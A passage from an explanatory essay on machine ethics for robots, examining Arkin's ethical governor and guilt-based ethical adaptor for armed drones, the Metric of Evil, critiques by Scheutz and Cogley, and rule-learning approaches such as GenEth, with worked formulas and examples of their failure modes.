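The soldiers at the funeral were protected because they were in a cemetery. If they were burying their comrade in an open field with no cultural landmark nearby, the prohibition would not apply. None of the rules described for the demonstration mentions funerals, and the drone has orders to attack groups of soldiers, so the governor would permit the attack if no civilians were at risk.

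A rule can't apply to a fact for which it has no term. The programmers could add "target is a funeral" to the list of statements if the perception software could recognise one. But they would have to anticipate funerals, prisoner exchanges, truces to collect the dead and every other such case.

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* gives an example of the same weakness outside war. It describes hypothetical software with only simple rules against obvious and immediate harm, such as firing a loaded gun at someone. These rules would allow the software to recommend making methamphetamine and selling it to recovering addicts. A rule against selling illegal drugs would not solve the problem, because the system could invent an equally addictive drug that no law yet covers. The paper proposes building ethical control into the robot's operating system.

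Arkin answers that war is a better place to start than most because people have already written the rules. In a conversation published by the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he says he began with a robot for war and not a robot babysitter because "the law is clear". The hard part, he says, is interpreting the situation. That is a fair reply to the drug example, since nobody has written a code for babysitters as detailed as the Geneva Conventions. But it doesn't settle the case of the soldiers in the field, who are lawful targets that a human officer might still choose to spare.

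The requirement for an obligation is a better defence because forgetting to write one only makes the robot hold fire, whereas forgetting a prohibition lets an attack through. Commanders can therefore write narrow obligations. If the mission rules said "attack soldiers who are firing or setting up weapons" instead of "attack groups of soldiers", the governor would block an attack on the funeral in the field even if it had no term for funerals. Network firewalls often work this way, blocking all traffic except the kinds on a list. However, the robot would also ignore many lawful targets that nobody had listed.

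### Legal words that have no fixed value

Even where a law exists, someone has to turn it into conditions that a program can test. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists this first among the "daunting problems" that remain.

The cultural property rule is a mild example of the difficulty. It applies when a target is "within proximity" of a landmark, so a programmer has to choose a distance. With a 100-metre limit, the rule might not protect a chapel that the blast would wreck, and with a two-kilometre limit it might forbid any attack in an old town. The law doesn't set this distance, because it forbids attacking the chapel but has no rule about how close to it a target can be.

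Exceptions are harder to program. The demonstration's hospital rule follows the wording of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which civilian hospitals may never be the object of attack. The convention's next article removes that protection if one side uses a hospital to harm the enemy, but only after due warning. To include this exception, programmers would need tests for "acts harmful to the enemy" and for whether the warning gave people enough time. The prototype's rule leaves the exception out, which is sensible because a robot that never attacks hospitals is stricter than the law requires. The same method works wherever the terms that are hard to test for appear in an exception that would allow an attack.

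It does not work for "excessive", a word in the prohibition itself. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives no figures for the civilian harm and military gain that an attacker has to weigh against each other. The governor replaces this weighing with its table, which fixes the answers before the mission starts. But the military gain can change during the mission. A convoy carrying shells to a battle may matter a great deal at noon and hardly at all at one o'clock if the battle has ended. Unless someone lowers the convoy's score, the governor will still accept as many civilian deaths as it did at noon.

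In defence of the table, human officers have no formula for "excessive" either. Lawyers could write, debate and publish the table in advance, which they can't do with an officer's judgement in the moment. A strict enough table would also forbid nearly everything a court might call excessive. But clear limits don't make the inputs right, because the commander still chooses the target's score. A commander who scores every convoy as 5 has removed the limit.

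### The metric of evil

Another project with US Army funding tried to express a whole moral judgement in numbers. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes the Metric of Evil, a program that researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville developed. Reed worked on it. A commander uses it to find out which of two possible operations is less evil. The researchers did not design it to control robots, but Reed and Jones consider it a necessary step in that direction.

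The user estimates 27 consequences of each operation, such as soldiers killed, civilians made homeless, cultural buildings destroyed and treaties broken. The program then calculates

E = Σ nᵢᴰ × mᵢᶠ × wᵢ

Here nᵢ is the amount of each harm, mᵢ is a number for how intentional it is, and wᵢ is its weight. The exponent D controls how much each additional death or ruined building adds, and the exponent F controls how much intention matters.

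To set the weights, the researchers asked 35 people to compare the actions of different sides in historical conflicts, such as those of the United States and the Taliban in Afghanistan. Twenty were Army officers, sergeants or civilian staff, and the others were religious professionals and professors. The researchers adjusted the weights until the program agreed with these people as often as possible about which side had done more evil.

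The version that agreed best gave 90% of the weight to civilians killed, 7% to civilians captured or missing, and 3% to enemies captured or missing. The other 24 consequences received no weight. Under this version, an operation that wounded a thousand civilians and destroyed their water supply would be no more evil than one that did neither, if the numbers killed, captured and missing were the same. Losses among the operation's own soldiers would not count either.

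The fitted value of D was 0.5, so the program takes the square root of the number of deaths. A raid that kills 100 civilians scores 10. If the same number died in 100 separate raids, one in each, the scores would add up to 100.

The 35 experts probably didn't believe any of this. The researchers chose the numbers that best reproduced the experts' answers to a few questions, and those numbers can be wrong for anything the questions didn't test. Reed and Jones write that four historical cases and 35 experts are too few for general conclusions, and they suggest adding cases with few civilian deaths but a lot of other harm. Some of the experts had also replaced the project's definition of evil with their own. The research team declined to call the program suitable for practical use.

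The argument for continuing is that crude formulas can still improve decisions. Reed and Jones cite work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which simple weighted sums did better than human judges, even with weights chosen at random, as long as they used the right inputs. People are bad at combining different kinds of information, such as a student's grades and test scores. But researchers in those studies could later check which students did well. No later result shows how evil an operation was, so the Alabama team had only expert opinion to compare its program with.

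The governor has two advantages over the metric. It keeps the protection of hospitals and cultural sites out of the calculation, so bad weights can't reduce that protection to zero. It can also reject every available attack, whereas the metric only ranks two operations, and the less evil one may still be a crime. But the governor's table has the same weakness as the metric's weights, and less evidence to support it. The Alabama researchers compared their numbers with the judgements of 35 people, while Arkin's group made up its table for the demonstration.

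Reed and Jones also discuss a claim by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren that any program that delivers moral verdicts has to oversimplify its inputs, and that one that avoids this can only point out considerations for a person to weigh. If McLaren is right, a better table would not solve the problem of deciding what counts as "excessive". The governor could report that an attack would probably kill two people in a taxi and leave a human to decide whether attacking the convoy justified those deaths, but the robot would then lose the independence that the Army project set out to explore.

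### When holding fire is also wrong

Even if the governor's rules and numbers were right, it might be a mistake to give this work to a separate component. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, thinks moral reasoning has to be part of the whole control system. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, he makes his case by trying to repair a simple robot.

The robot has a rule to perform action A in a certain situation. A turns out to be wrong there, so a programmer adds a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check first. With A forbidden, the robot does nothing, which may also be wrong, so the programmer adds "do nothing" to the list and tells the robot to choose the best action that isn't on it. But sometimes every action is on the list, and the robot does nothing even though that is forbidden too.

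The programmer could let the robot pick whichever action scores highest by its usual measure of success. That measure might count battery charge and time but not injuries, so it would have to include moral harm. Someone must then decide how to weigh moral harm against the other factors. A robot that finds a badly wounded person shouldn't call for help and wait merely because carrying the person to hospital would use a lot of energy. Some acts, such as killing a person, arguably should be ruled out whatever their score. Scheutz concludes that such fixes are inadequate, and that robots need to recognise when a situation is morally charged, reason explicitly about duties and values, and justify breaking a rule when they have to.

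One of his examples is a care robot that must consult a supervisor before it gives out medicine. The patient wakes in terrible pain and the robot knows that a painkiller would be safe, but the wireless connection is down, so the robot must either break the rule or leave the patient in pain. In another example, a warehouse robot stops as a safety measure because a worker has come close, but the stop causes an injury because the worker was about to dash past and runs into the robot.

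The ethical governor avoids Scheutz's dead end by keeping "do nothing" off the list of forbidden actions. That is reasonable for a drone hunting convoys, since a convoy that escapes today may be a target tomorrow, but much less reasonable for a robot protecting people. Suppose an armed drone is guarding a refugee camp, and gunmen start shooting into the camp from beside a mosque. The cultural property rule blocks any attack on them because of where they are, so the governor never searches for a weapon that would leave the mosque undamaged. Refugees die even though the governor has worked as its designers intended, because their formal requirement covers only harm that the robot inflicts.

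Arkin's group can reply that the governor reports the blocked attack, so a commander can send soldiers or take responsibility for an override. The design also reflects a common moral view that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. But both replies depend on time and circumstances. If the gunmen need two minutes and the commander needs five, the report comes too late.

Scheutz doesn't single out the governor for criticism, and he lists a paper by Arkin and his student Patrick Ulam among earlier calls for moral capacities deep inside a robot's control system. He admits that nobody knows exactly what human moral competence consists of, and he names how to choose between several forbidden actions as an open research question. His alternative is a research programme, unlike the governor, which is at least a working prototype.

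Dennis and Fisher (2018), computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, defend the separate component in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. In their design, specialised programs each assess a proposed action for one concern, such as safety or privacy, and pass their findings to an "ethical arbiter", which decides. Because the ethical reasoning is all in one place, engineers can check it separately from the software that supplies the facts, whereas they would have to check the whole controller if the reasoning were spread through it. Such a check could have caught the missing branch in the 2009 outline.

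Dennis and Fisher agree with Scheutz that a veto is not enough. They want ethical software to be able to suggest actions as well as block them, and their design leaves room for an arbiter that asks the controller for new plans. They also describe ETHAN, an earlier system for unmanned aircraft that ranks possible violations by seriousness. When every plan breaks some rule, ETHAN picks the plan with the least serious violation. This deals with Scheutz's dead end without rebuilding the robot, provided people can agree on the ranking. At the refugee camp, an arbiter of this kind might rank damage to a mosque as less serious than the deaths of refugees. But it would need a program to detect that the refugees were in danger, and the governor's collateral damage estimator estimates only harm from the robot's own weapons.

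### Ethical behavioural control

Arkin's own design includes a way to put ethics deeper inside the robot, by applying the rules to each behaviour separately. Arkin and Briggs give the requirement as

∀ sⱼ : βᵢ(sⱼ) → rᵢⱼ ∉ R(l-unethical)

No response rᵢⱼ of a behaviour βᵢ to a stimulus sⱼ may be both lethal and unethical. The governor applies this test once, to the combined response of all the behaviours.

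Without behavioural control, a behaviour for attacking tanks could keep proposing to fire at a tank outside a hospital, and the governor would have to block it every time. If the governor had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly allowing each proposal, and these errors were independent, the attack would have about a 10% chance of getting through in a hundred proposals. With behavioural control, the behaviour itself would take account of the hospital and might propose following the tank until it had moved away.

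In his final report to the Army, Arkin recommends both designing behaviours with ethical constraints from the start and suppressing unethical actions after the controller proposes them. Even with constrained behaviours, the robot would still need the governor for responses that are harmful only in combination. For example, one behaviour might aim a gun at a tank while another swerves the vehicle, so that the gun points at a house when it fires.

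Behavioural control would also be more work. Engineers would have to write the relevant rules into every behaviour that can lead to lethal force, and check them again after every change. Arkin's group never implemented it, and Arkin lists keeping behaviours within ethical limits as an unsolved problem. Behavioural control would not satisfy Scheutz either, because a behaviour that never proposes an unlawful attack still gives the robot no reason to help the refugees.

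As a second line of defence, it would be most useful against mistakes in the governor's own rules or code. It would be much less useful against mistakes about the world, because the behaviours and the governor rely on the same perception software. If that software misidentified an ambulance as a tank, the behaviour would propose an attack and the governor would permit it.

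## How the robot restricts itself after causing harm

If the governor permits an attack on a misidentified ambulance, the remaining safeguard in Arkin's design is the ethical adaptor, which works only after the robot has fired. After each attack, the adaptor compares the actual harm with the harm the governor estimated beforehand. If the actual harm was clearly greater, the adaptor raises a number called the guilt variable. As this number grows, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

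Arkin and colleagues chose guilt from a psychologist's list of moral emotions that also includes shame, anger and compassion. In the psychology they draw on, guilt is about a particular act rather than the whole person, as shame is, and it tends to make people change what they do. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin gives the adaptor the same purpose of making the event that caused the guilt less likely to happen again.

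### When the guilt variable rises

One trigger is human criticism. If an operator or another member of friendly forces criticises what the robot did, the guilt variable goes up.

The other trigger is a check that runs automatically each time the robot fires at a target. The robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It counts three types of damage: civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. For each type i, the guilt variable rises if

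dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

Here dᵢ is the damage found after the attack, d̂ᵢ is the governor's estimate before it, and tᵢ is a margin that the designers choose. If the governor estimated three civilian casualties, the variable rises after four or more casualties when the margin is zero, or six or more when it is two.

### How much it rises

The adaptor then calculates how much to add:

guilt = a × (β − θ)

β measures how serious the incident was. θ is the robot's guilt threshold, which someone sets before the mission, and a higher θ means that each incident adds less. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission gets more important. To find β, the adaptor multiplies the amounts of four kinds of harm by their weights and adds up the results. It also adds a term τ, which comes from operator input and so gives criticism a way into the formula.

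In the published demonstration, a simulated unmanned helicopter armed with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two kill zones. In the first zone, it bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians would die and no building would suffer excessive damage. Ground troops then find that the bomb killed two civilians, and the helicopter's sensors detect a badly damaged civilian building.

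| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Weight × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The last two amounts are steps of severity, not numbers of people or buildings. The estimate was "none" and the result was "low", which counts as an error of one step. The mission has medium importance, so a is 0.75. Arkin and colleagues leave θ out of the calculation, which amounts to setting it to zero. The attack therefore adds

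0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

to a variable with a maximum of 100.

With θ set to 10, the attack would add 50.25 to the robot's guilt. The formula subtracts θ from each incident separately. A robot that made many small errors, each with a β below θ, would therefore never accumulate guilt, even though a run of small errors can be good evidence that something is wrong.

Arkin and colleagues call all these values arbitrary. They describe the weights as placeholders and the prototype as a proof of concept, and suggest that designers could find better values through simulation or a learning method that did not yet exist. But some problems would remain even with different values.

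The third and fourth kinds of harm are defined as harm beyond what military necessity allows, but the example counts harm beyond the estimate. The governor's table permits low and even medium damage for a target with a military necessity of 3, the middle of the scale. If the adaptor applied that table literally, the bombing would have exceeded no limit. Only the two deaths would count, and the guilt variable would rise by 1.5 instead of 57.75.

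The infinite weight causes a different problem in standard computer arithmetic, where zero times infinity gives a special value called "not a number" instead of zero. Any test of whether this value is above a threshold comes out false, so a robot whose programmer copied the formula literally would never switch off a weapon. The prototype must have avoided this, because its weapons did switch off.

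The infinite weight also means that a single friendly casualty raises the guilt variable to its maximum. With a weight of 1 and a medium-importance mission, it would take 134 civilian casualties within the permitted limits to do the same. There is some reason for a difference, since an army usually knows where its own troops are, and hitting them is strong evidence of a fault. But such a lopsided weighting is hard to reconcile with Walzer's principle of double intention, which the design is supposed to follow.

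### The psychological model behind the formula

The formula comes from the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, who wanted to predict whether someone would feel guilty in a given situation. *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses* (Smits, 2003) describes their study. They asked 46 high-school students to describe situations in which they had felt guilty, and picked ten, including copying someone's homework and having a borrowed jacket stolen. Then 268 students aged 17 to 19 imagined themselves in each situation and said whether they would feel they had violated a norm, worry about what they had done, want to make up for it, and feel guilty.

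The model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × (β − θ)

P is the probability that a person feels guilty. β is how strongly the situation tends to cause guilt, θ is the person's threshold for feeling guilty, and a is how strongly P depends on the difference between β and θ. For a student with a θ of 0, the stolen jacket (β = 0.819, a = 1) gives a 69% chance of feeling guilty, while copying homework (β = −0.821, a = 3) gives 8%.

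β is again a weighted sum. Worrying had the largest weight, 0.591, followed by wanting to make amends at 0.300 and violating a norm at 0.245. The values of β calculated this way had a correlation of 0.99 with values estimated directly from the students' answers about guilt.

That is a good fit, but it doesn't support the robot's numbers, because Arkin's group kept little except the shape of the formula. Their version gives an amount of guilt instead of a probability. They replaced the three components with casualties and building damage, and used *a* to represent the importance of the mission. They chose the weights by hand, whereas Smits and De Boeck estimated theirs from data. The two components with the most weight in the students' guilt, worrying and wanting to make amends, have no counterpart in the robot.

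Another limitation of the model is that it predicts only whether people feel guilty, while the adaptor needs a rule for what to do next. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how guilt produces ethical behaviour, so they had to invent this rule.

### What the guilt variable changes

Before the mission, people sort the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and give each class a guilt threshold, with lower thresholds for more destructive classes. When the robot's guilt variable passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission.

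In the demonstration, a guilt value of 57.75 is above the threshold for bombs but not for missiles. The helicopter therefore attacks its next target, in the second kill zone, with missiles. Again more civilians die than the governor estimated. The guilt variable reaches 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon. The helicopter can stay in the area and do reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until people review the mission or an operator overrides the ban.

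The guilt variable never falls during a mission without an override, so the robot can't regain the use of its bombs by attacking more carefully. This makes the restriction hard to escape, but it also keeps it in place even when it was imposed by mistake. If ground troops report two dead civilians and later discover that both were enemy soldiers, the robot still can't use its bombs. A robot on a long mission may also lose all its weapons through occasional errors, even if it makes fewer errors per attack than a robot on a short one.

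How much the restriction helps depends on what went wrong. A robot that underestimates how many people live near its targets would do far less damage with missiles, which endanger a much smaller area than bombs. But if it mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle, losing its bombs won't save the people inside, because it can still fire missiles or a chain gun at them.

### Importance counts twice

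The demonstration sets a to 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The table shows what the first bombing would have added in each case, and what would happen if the robot repeated the error.

| Mission importance | a | Guilt after one attack | Guilt after two | Attack that triggers the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 154 | Second |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 115.5 | Second |
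| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 77 | Third |

On a high-importance mission, the robot could mistakenly kill two civilians in each of two attacks and still be allowed a third, though perhaps with a smaller weapon.

By then, importance has already affected the governor's decision, because the governor allows more civilian harm when a target's military necessity is high. The governor scores the target and the adaptor scores the mission, but important missions tend to have important targets. Importance therefore raises the amount of harm the robot may cause, and then reduces the penalty if the harm turns out even worse. Since a multiplies everything in the brackets, an operator's criticism also counts for only half as much on a high-importance mission as on a low-importance one.

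One argument for the discount is that disarming a robot during a decisive battle could lead to more deaths than disarming it on a routine patrol. But two unexpected deaths are equally good evidence of a faulty estimate on either mission. A clearer design would leave importance out of the guilt variable and raise the weapon thresholds on important missions instead. With suitable thresholds, the weapons would switch off at exactly the same points as under the discount. The guilt variable would then measure the size of the errors, and commanders would have to state openly how much error they would tolerate.

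### Harm that adds little or nothing

If the governor permits an attack on an important target after estimating ten civilian deaths, and exactly ten civilians die, the robot's own check adds no guilt because nothing exceeded the estimate. If the same attack is part of a high-importance mission and also damages a building one step more than estimated and permitted, the guilt variable rises by 0.5 × (10 × 1 + 1 × 25) = 17.5. The building accounts for 12.5 of this, and the ten deaths for 5.

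Arkin's group could reply that the adaptor exists to catch errors, and that the governor has already accounted for the deaths it expected. That is consistent, but it leaves a gap for the most important targets, because the governor's table sets no limit on damage when military necessity is 5. If a faulty estimator predicted enormous casualties every time, the governor would still permit any attack on these targets that broke no prohibition. The actual harm would never exceed the prediction, so the robot could go on killing civilians without the adaptor ever raising the guilt variable.

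The adaptor also can't respond to harm that nobody reports and the robot doesn't detect. In the demonstration, ground troops discovered the two deaths. Without them, the helicopter would have registered only the damage to the building, and the guilt variable would have risen by 0.75 × 25 = 18.75, about a third of the published figure. Drones often attack places with no friendly troops nearby, and a collapsed roof may hide everyone under it from aerial view. The design accepts criticism from operators and friendly forces, so a complaint from the victims' family has no effect unless someone on the robot's side passes it on.

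The robot would also fail to detect some of its own errors. If it mistakes a farmer for a fighter before an attack, it may well make the same mistake when it examines his body. It would then record one dead fighter and no civilian casualties, as the governor predicted.

### Restriction without a diagnosis

Civilians died in the second kill zone even though the adaptor had switched off the bombs. If an old map that left out new houses caused the first error, the helicopter would still have been using it. Each robot has its own guilt variable, so other aircraft with the same map would keep all their weapons.

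The adaptor responds in the same way whether a total of 57.75 comes from an old map, a faulty bomb or a family that walked into the blast area after the bomb was released. This fits poorly with the reason for choosing guilt. Arkin and colleagues adopt a distinction in which guilt is a negative judgment of a specific act, and shame is a negative judgment of the one who did it. Adding up unrelated errors and then restricting the robot everywhere is closer to shame.

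They planned a further step, after-action reflection, in which the causes of the harm could lead to new prohibitions, but they had not built it. They claim only that, even without this step, a robot able "to throw down one's arms" after unexpected events is better than one with no such mechanism, and that the system always acts less destructively when outcomes are uncertain.

Restricting a robot's weapons after it causes harm is mostly an improvement on having no mechanism at all. Stopping before anyone knows the cause is a sensible response to a dangerous fault. Many cars limit their engine power when they detect certain faults, and an air force may ground a pilot while it investigates an accident. But less destructive weapons don't guarantee less harm. In the governor's demonstration, missiles were much less likely than bombs to destroy a convoy, so a robot without bombs might attack several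 times and put bystanders at risk each time. And if the robot's job is to protect refugees from gunmen, a full ban on its weapons leaves the refugees undefended.

### Whether the number deserves to be called guilt

Arkin and colleagues say that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable, and that the robot has no inner sense of guilt like a person's. Arkin has described most roboticists as pragmatic about emotions and "somewhat irreverent towards biology". They ask what "emotions", however defined, let a robot do that it otherwise couldn't. By that standard, the adaptor would be just as useful if the variable were called an error score.

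They are less careful about compassion. The adaptor doesn't model it, but they argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war exhibits compassion because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. This argument is too broad, because a speed limiter that protects pedestrians would also count as compassionate.

Zac Cogley, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, defends a stronger use of the word "guilt" in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. He argues that human guilt is at least partly a way of correcting errors. When others blame us, guilt leads us to change how we think about the situation in which we chose wrongly. Robots that work among people will also make mistakes, so he thinks they need an equivalent, which he calls "machine guilt". The robot must be able to represent that it did something wrong and how serious the wrong was, though it doesn't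 need to feel pain or be conscious. It also needs a mechanism by which these representations change its assessment of the actions open to it.

Cogley cites the work of Arkin's group as a rudimentary example of a robot that uses moral emotions, but the adaptor meets only part of his definition. It measures how serious the harm was but does not represent which decision was wrong. After the first bombing, the governor would still estimate the same harm from an identical attack, and the attack would be prevented only because the bombs had been switched off. Cogley thinks it would be wrong to deploy a robot that makes moral distinctions in war but cannot update its representations after an error. His argument therefore supports building something better than the adaptor more than it supports using the adaptor.

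Human guilt is also a poor match for error correction in some cases. Under what philosophers call the control principle, people shouldn't feel guilty about outcomes they couldn't control. Aguiar, Hannikainen and Aguilar Barriga (2022), who studied reactions to accidents with ordinary and self-driving cars, note that people are inconsistent about this principle. The adaptor doesn't apply it at all, so if a child runs into the blast area after the robot has released a bomb, the guilt variable rises even though the decision may have been sound. A driver in a similar accident might feel guilty too, but the guilt doesn't reveal an error to correct in either case.

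A deeper objection is that nothing is at stake for the robot, since the helicopter is no worse off with its guilt variable at 100 than at 0. Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, distinguish keeping a robot's behaviour within permitted limits, which they illustrate with Arkin's architecture, from giving it the abilities it needs for moral interaction. They argue that the second task requires a motivational component that gives the robot an orientation towards itself and a basis for appraising situations. Someone who betrays a friend, for example, feels guilty partly because the friendship matters to them.

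Cogley and his opponents differ over whether guilt is defined by what it does or by what it means to the one who has it. An army that wants fewer civilian deaths does not need to settle this question, because a feeling of remorse would not correct the map. But the word "guilt" could still mislead people, who may assume that the robot understands what it did and will try to avoid doing it again. The adaptor provides no such understanding. Arkin himself warns that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines.

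Arkin has nevertheless continued to work with moral emotions. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project on using moral emotions to mediate between a robot's ethical frameworks when they recommend different actions. An emotion would then help the robot choose an action, whereas the adaptor's guilt variable only restricts the robot after something has gone wrong.

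Other researchers want to give robots the concerns that Gomila and Amengual find missing. In *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*, Balkenius, Canamero and colleagues propose that a robot's morality should start from internal values that arise from its own body, and develop as it interacts with its surroundings and with others. They believe this could lay the foundation for robots that can feel guilt, shame and pride. But an armed robot that cared about its own body would have a reason to shoot first, which would weaken Arkin's argument that a robot can hold its fire because it has no need to defend itself.

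## How a past error could become a new rule

The simulated helicopter lost the use of its bombs after killing two civilians, but its rules stayed the same. It could have repeated the mistake as soon as the bombs were restored after a review. To prevent this, Arkin's group planned after-action reflection, a review that could turn the causes of harm into new prohibitions, but had not implemented it as of 2012.

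They do not seem to have built it later. Arkin had already listed adapting a robot's rules after a violation as an unsolved problem. When Arkin and colleagues described the adaptor again in 2019, they mentioned its guilt model and simulation results, but no prohibitions it had learned.

Restricting a robot is much easier than teaching it a new rule. The adaptor can switch off a weapon based only on a number for how bad the harm was, but writing a useful prohibition requires someone to know why the harm happened and which other situations are like it.

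### A delivery robot and a parked van

Suppose a delivery robot drives along the edge of a street at its normal speed of 4 metres per second, about 14 km/h. A woman steps out from behind a parked van, 2.5 metres ahead of it. The robot takes half a second to react, and its brakes then take 2 metres per second off its speed every second. From a speed of v, its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.5v + v²/4

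At 4 metres per second the robot needs 6 metres to stop, so it hits her at almost full speed. At 2 metres per second it would need 2 metres and would stop just short of her.

To prevent an error from happening again, the robot or its operators must detect it, trace its cause, work out which cases a new rule should cover, add the rule, and check that it does not interfere with the existing ones.

Even detection can fail. The robot's bump sensor registers a knock when the robot hits a person, but also when it hits a kerb or a bin. It also registers a knock when a pedestrian trips over the stationary robot, even though the robot has done nothing wrong. And a robot that learns only from knocks would ignore the man who jumped out of its way at the same van the day before, although it could have learned the same lesson from that near miss.

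The cause could be the robot's speed, worn brakes, or a camera that recognised the woman too late. If the brakes were worn, a new rule about vans would leave the robot just as dangerous at every pedestrian crossing. Investigators need a record of what the robot sensed and decided. Dennis and Fisher mention a proposal for an "ethical black box" that would let investigators reconstruct a decision after something goes wrong. But a recording contains only what happened, and finding a cause also requires knowing what would have happened under different conditions. Here, investigators can use the formula to work out that half the speed would have prevented the collision, even with the same brakes and camera.

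### Three rules for the same accident

The robot's log might record a white van, a street name, a wet Tuesday and a woman in a dark coat. A single accident is consistent with a rule about any of these. The table compares three rules that are more plausible.

| Situation | Slow to 2 m/s beside parked vans | Never pass anything that could hide a person | Slow to 2 m/s within a metre of anything that could hide a person |
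|---|---|---|---|
| Another parked van | Slows | Refuses to pass | Slows |
| Tall hedge beside a garden gate | Stays at 4 m/s | Refuses to pass | Slows |
| Open street | Stays at 4 m/s | Stays at 4 m/s | Stays at 4 m/s |
| 200 metres of parked cars | Takes 50 seconds | Never arrives | Takes 100 seconds |

The rule about vans is too narrow, because a child can also run out from behind a hedge or between two parked cars. The rule against passing anything that could hide a person would have prevented the accident, but it would also prevent most deliveries.

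The last rule fits best, but the robot will still hit someone who steps out half a metre ahead, though with a quarter of the energy it would have had at full speed. A limit of 1 metre per second would be safer but would slow deliveries further. With more accident data, the owners could better estimate the risk under each limit, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept for punctual deliveries.

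One way to find the better rule is to change the details of the accident one at a time. The collision still happens if the van is replaced with a hedge or the day is Wednesday instead of Tuesday, so the rule shouldn't depend on either detail. If the robot drives at half the speed, the collision doesn't happen. But an engineer must already know that people can stand behind hedges, or a simulator must already include that fact, because the robot can't learn it from one accident with a van.

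Arkin's format for constraints could hold the new rule. It would be a prohibition, its origin would be the review of the collision, and its logical form might be "SpeedAbove2 AND WithinOneMetreOfHidingPlace". But as with funerals, the rule would have no effect until someone wrote perception software to recognise hiding places.

### When a new rule damages an old one

Suppose the robot already has a rule that it must clear any junction within 8 seconds, before the lights change. A 20-metre junction takes 5 seconds at full speed. If builders put up a tall fence along one side, the new speed limit applies and crossing takes 10 seconds. The robot would then still be in the road when the traffic started to move. It can obey both rules only by staying out of the junction.

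Engineers could look for such conflicts by replaying old journeys with the new rule in place, but they would find the conflict at the junction only if a robot had crossed a similar junction before.

Although a robot with Arkin's governor can always obey a new prohibition by holding fire, the prohibition can still make an attack worse because of how the governor searches for a position from which to release a weapon. In the earlier example with a bomb and a missile, the bomb was expected to kill one civilian if released from the south and six if released from the east, while a hospital ruled out the northern position. Suppose a review of some other accident adds a rule against releasing bombs from the south. For a target with a military necessity of 5, the governor's table permits any amount of harm, so both the southern and eastern releases were allowed before the new rule. With the south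 now forbidden, the search would settle on the east and accept six expected civilian deaths instead of one.

### Principles learned from ethicists

GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson, gets its principles from the judgements of ethicists, so it doesn't need someone to be hurt before it can learn one. Dennis and Fisher explain that the program describes a dilemma through ethical features, such as harm or respect for a person's autonomy, and scores each possible action on each feature. It then compares two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. With two features, the result is a point on a flat chart, and each further feature adds a dimension. GenEth uses the ethicists' verdicts to learn inequalities that divide this space into regions, each with a preferred action.

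This could help the delivery robot. Suppose its actions are scored on two features, safety and punctuality, and passing the van at full speed scores 3 points less on safety than slowing down, but 2 points more on punctuality. The ethicists prefer slowing down. On an open street, full speed costs only 1 point of safety for the same gain in punctuality, and they prefer full speed. For that gain, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable losses of safety must therefore lie between 1 and 3 points. These two judgments don't settle whether a loss of 2 points is acceptable, but the program's owners can ask the ethicists about such a case before the robot encounters one.

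The Andersons first used GenEth on its own, to capture what medical ethicists thought about scenarios people had written by hand. They and a colleague, Berenz, later connected it to a simulator for Nao, a small humanoid robot. The simulated robot had six possible actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication, and notifying an overseer of a problem. It repeatedly evaluated these actions against eight features, and it could justify a choice by stating how two actions compared and which part of the principle applied. This is an advantage over the guilt variable, which contains no information about what was wrong with an action.

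However, GenEth corrects mistakes in weighing competing considerations, and the delivery robot's builders made a factual mistake. None of them thought punctuality mattered more than a woman's safety, but they failed to see that passing a van at 4 metres per second was dangerous. If they had given that action a good safety score, GenEth would have applied its principle correctly and approved it. The method is better suited to cases such as a care robot that nags a patient about pills, where the facts are clear and the builders gave too little weight to the patient's autonomy.

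The choice of features also limits what the program can learn. Dennis and Fisher point out that the Nao study treated "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, as an ethical feature alongside the more abstract "good". They consider it an open question what makes a feature suitable. If no feature represents or reflects hidden space, the program cannot learn a rule about it, however many verdicts it receives.

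### A memory of past dilemmas

Arkin's later project with Jason Borenstein and Alan Wagner would give a robot a memory of ethical cases. In the 2019 plan, each case records a situation and the right action under each of three ethical theories. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Under Kant's theory, some duties apply whatever the consequences. W. D. Ross proposed a set of duties, any of which can give way to a more important one in a particular case.

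When the robot meets a new situation, it looks for a similar case and adapts the old solution, a technique called case-based reasoning. If the theories disagree, another component chooses between them, taking into account the situation and the emotional state of the people involved. To do so, it calculates a level of empathy with the same formula that the adaptor uses for guilt.

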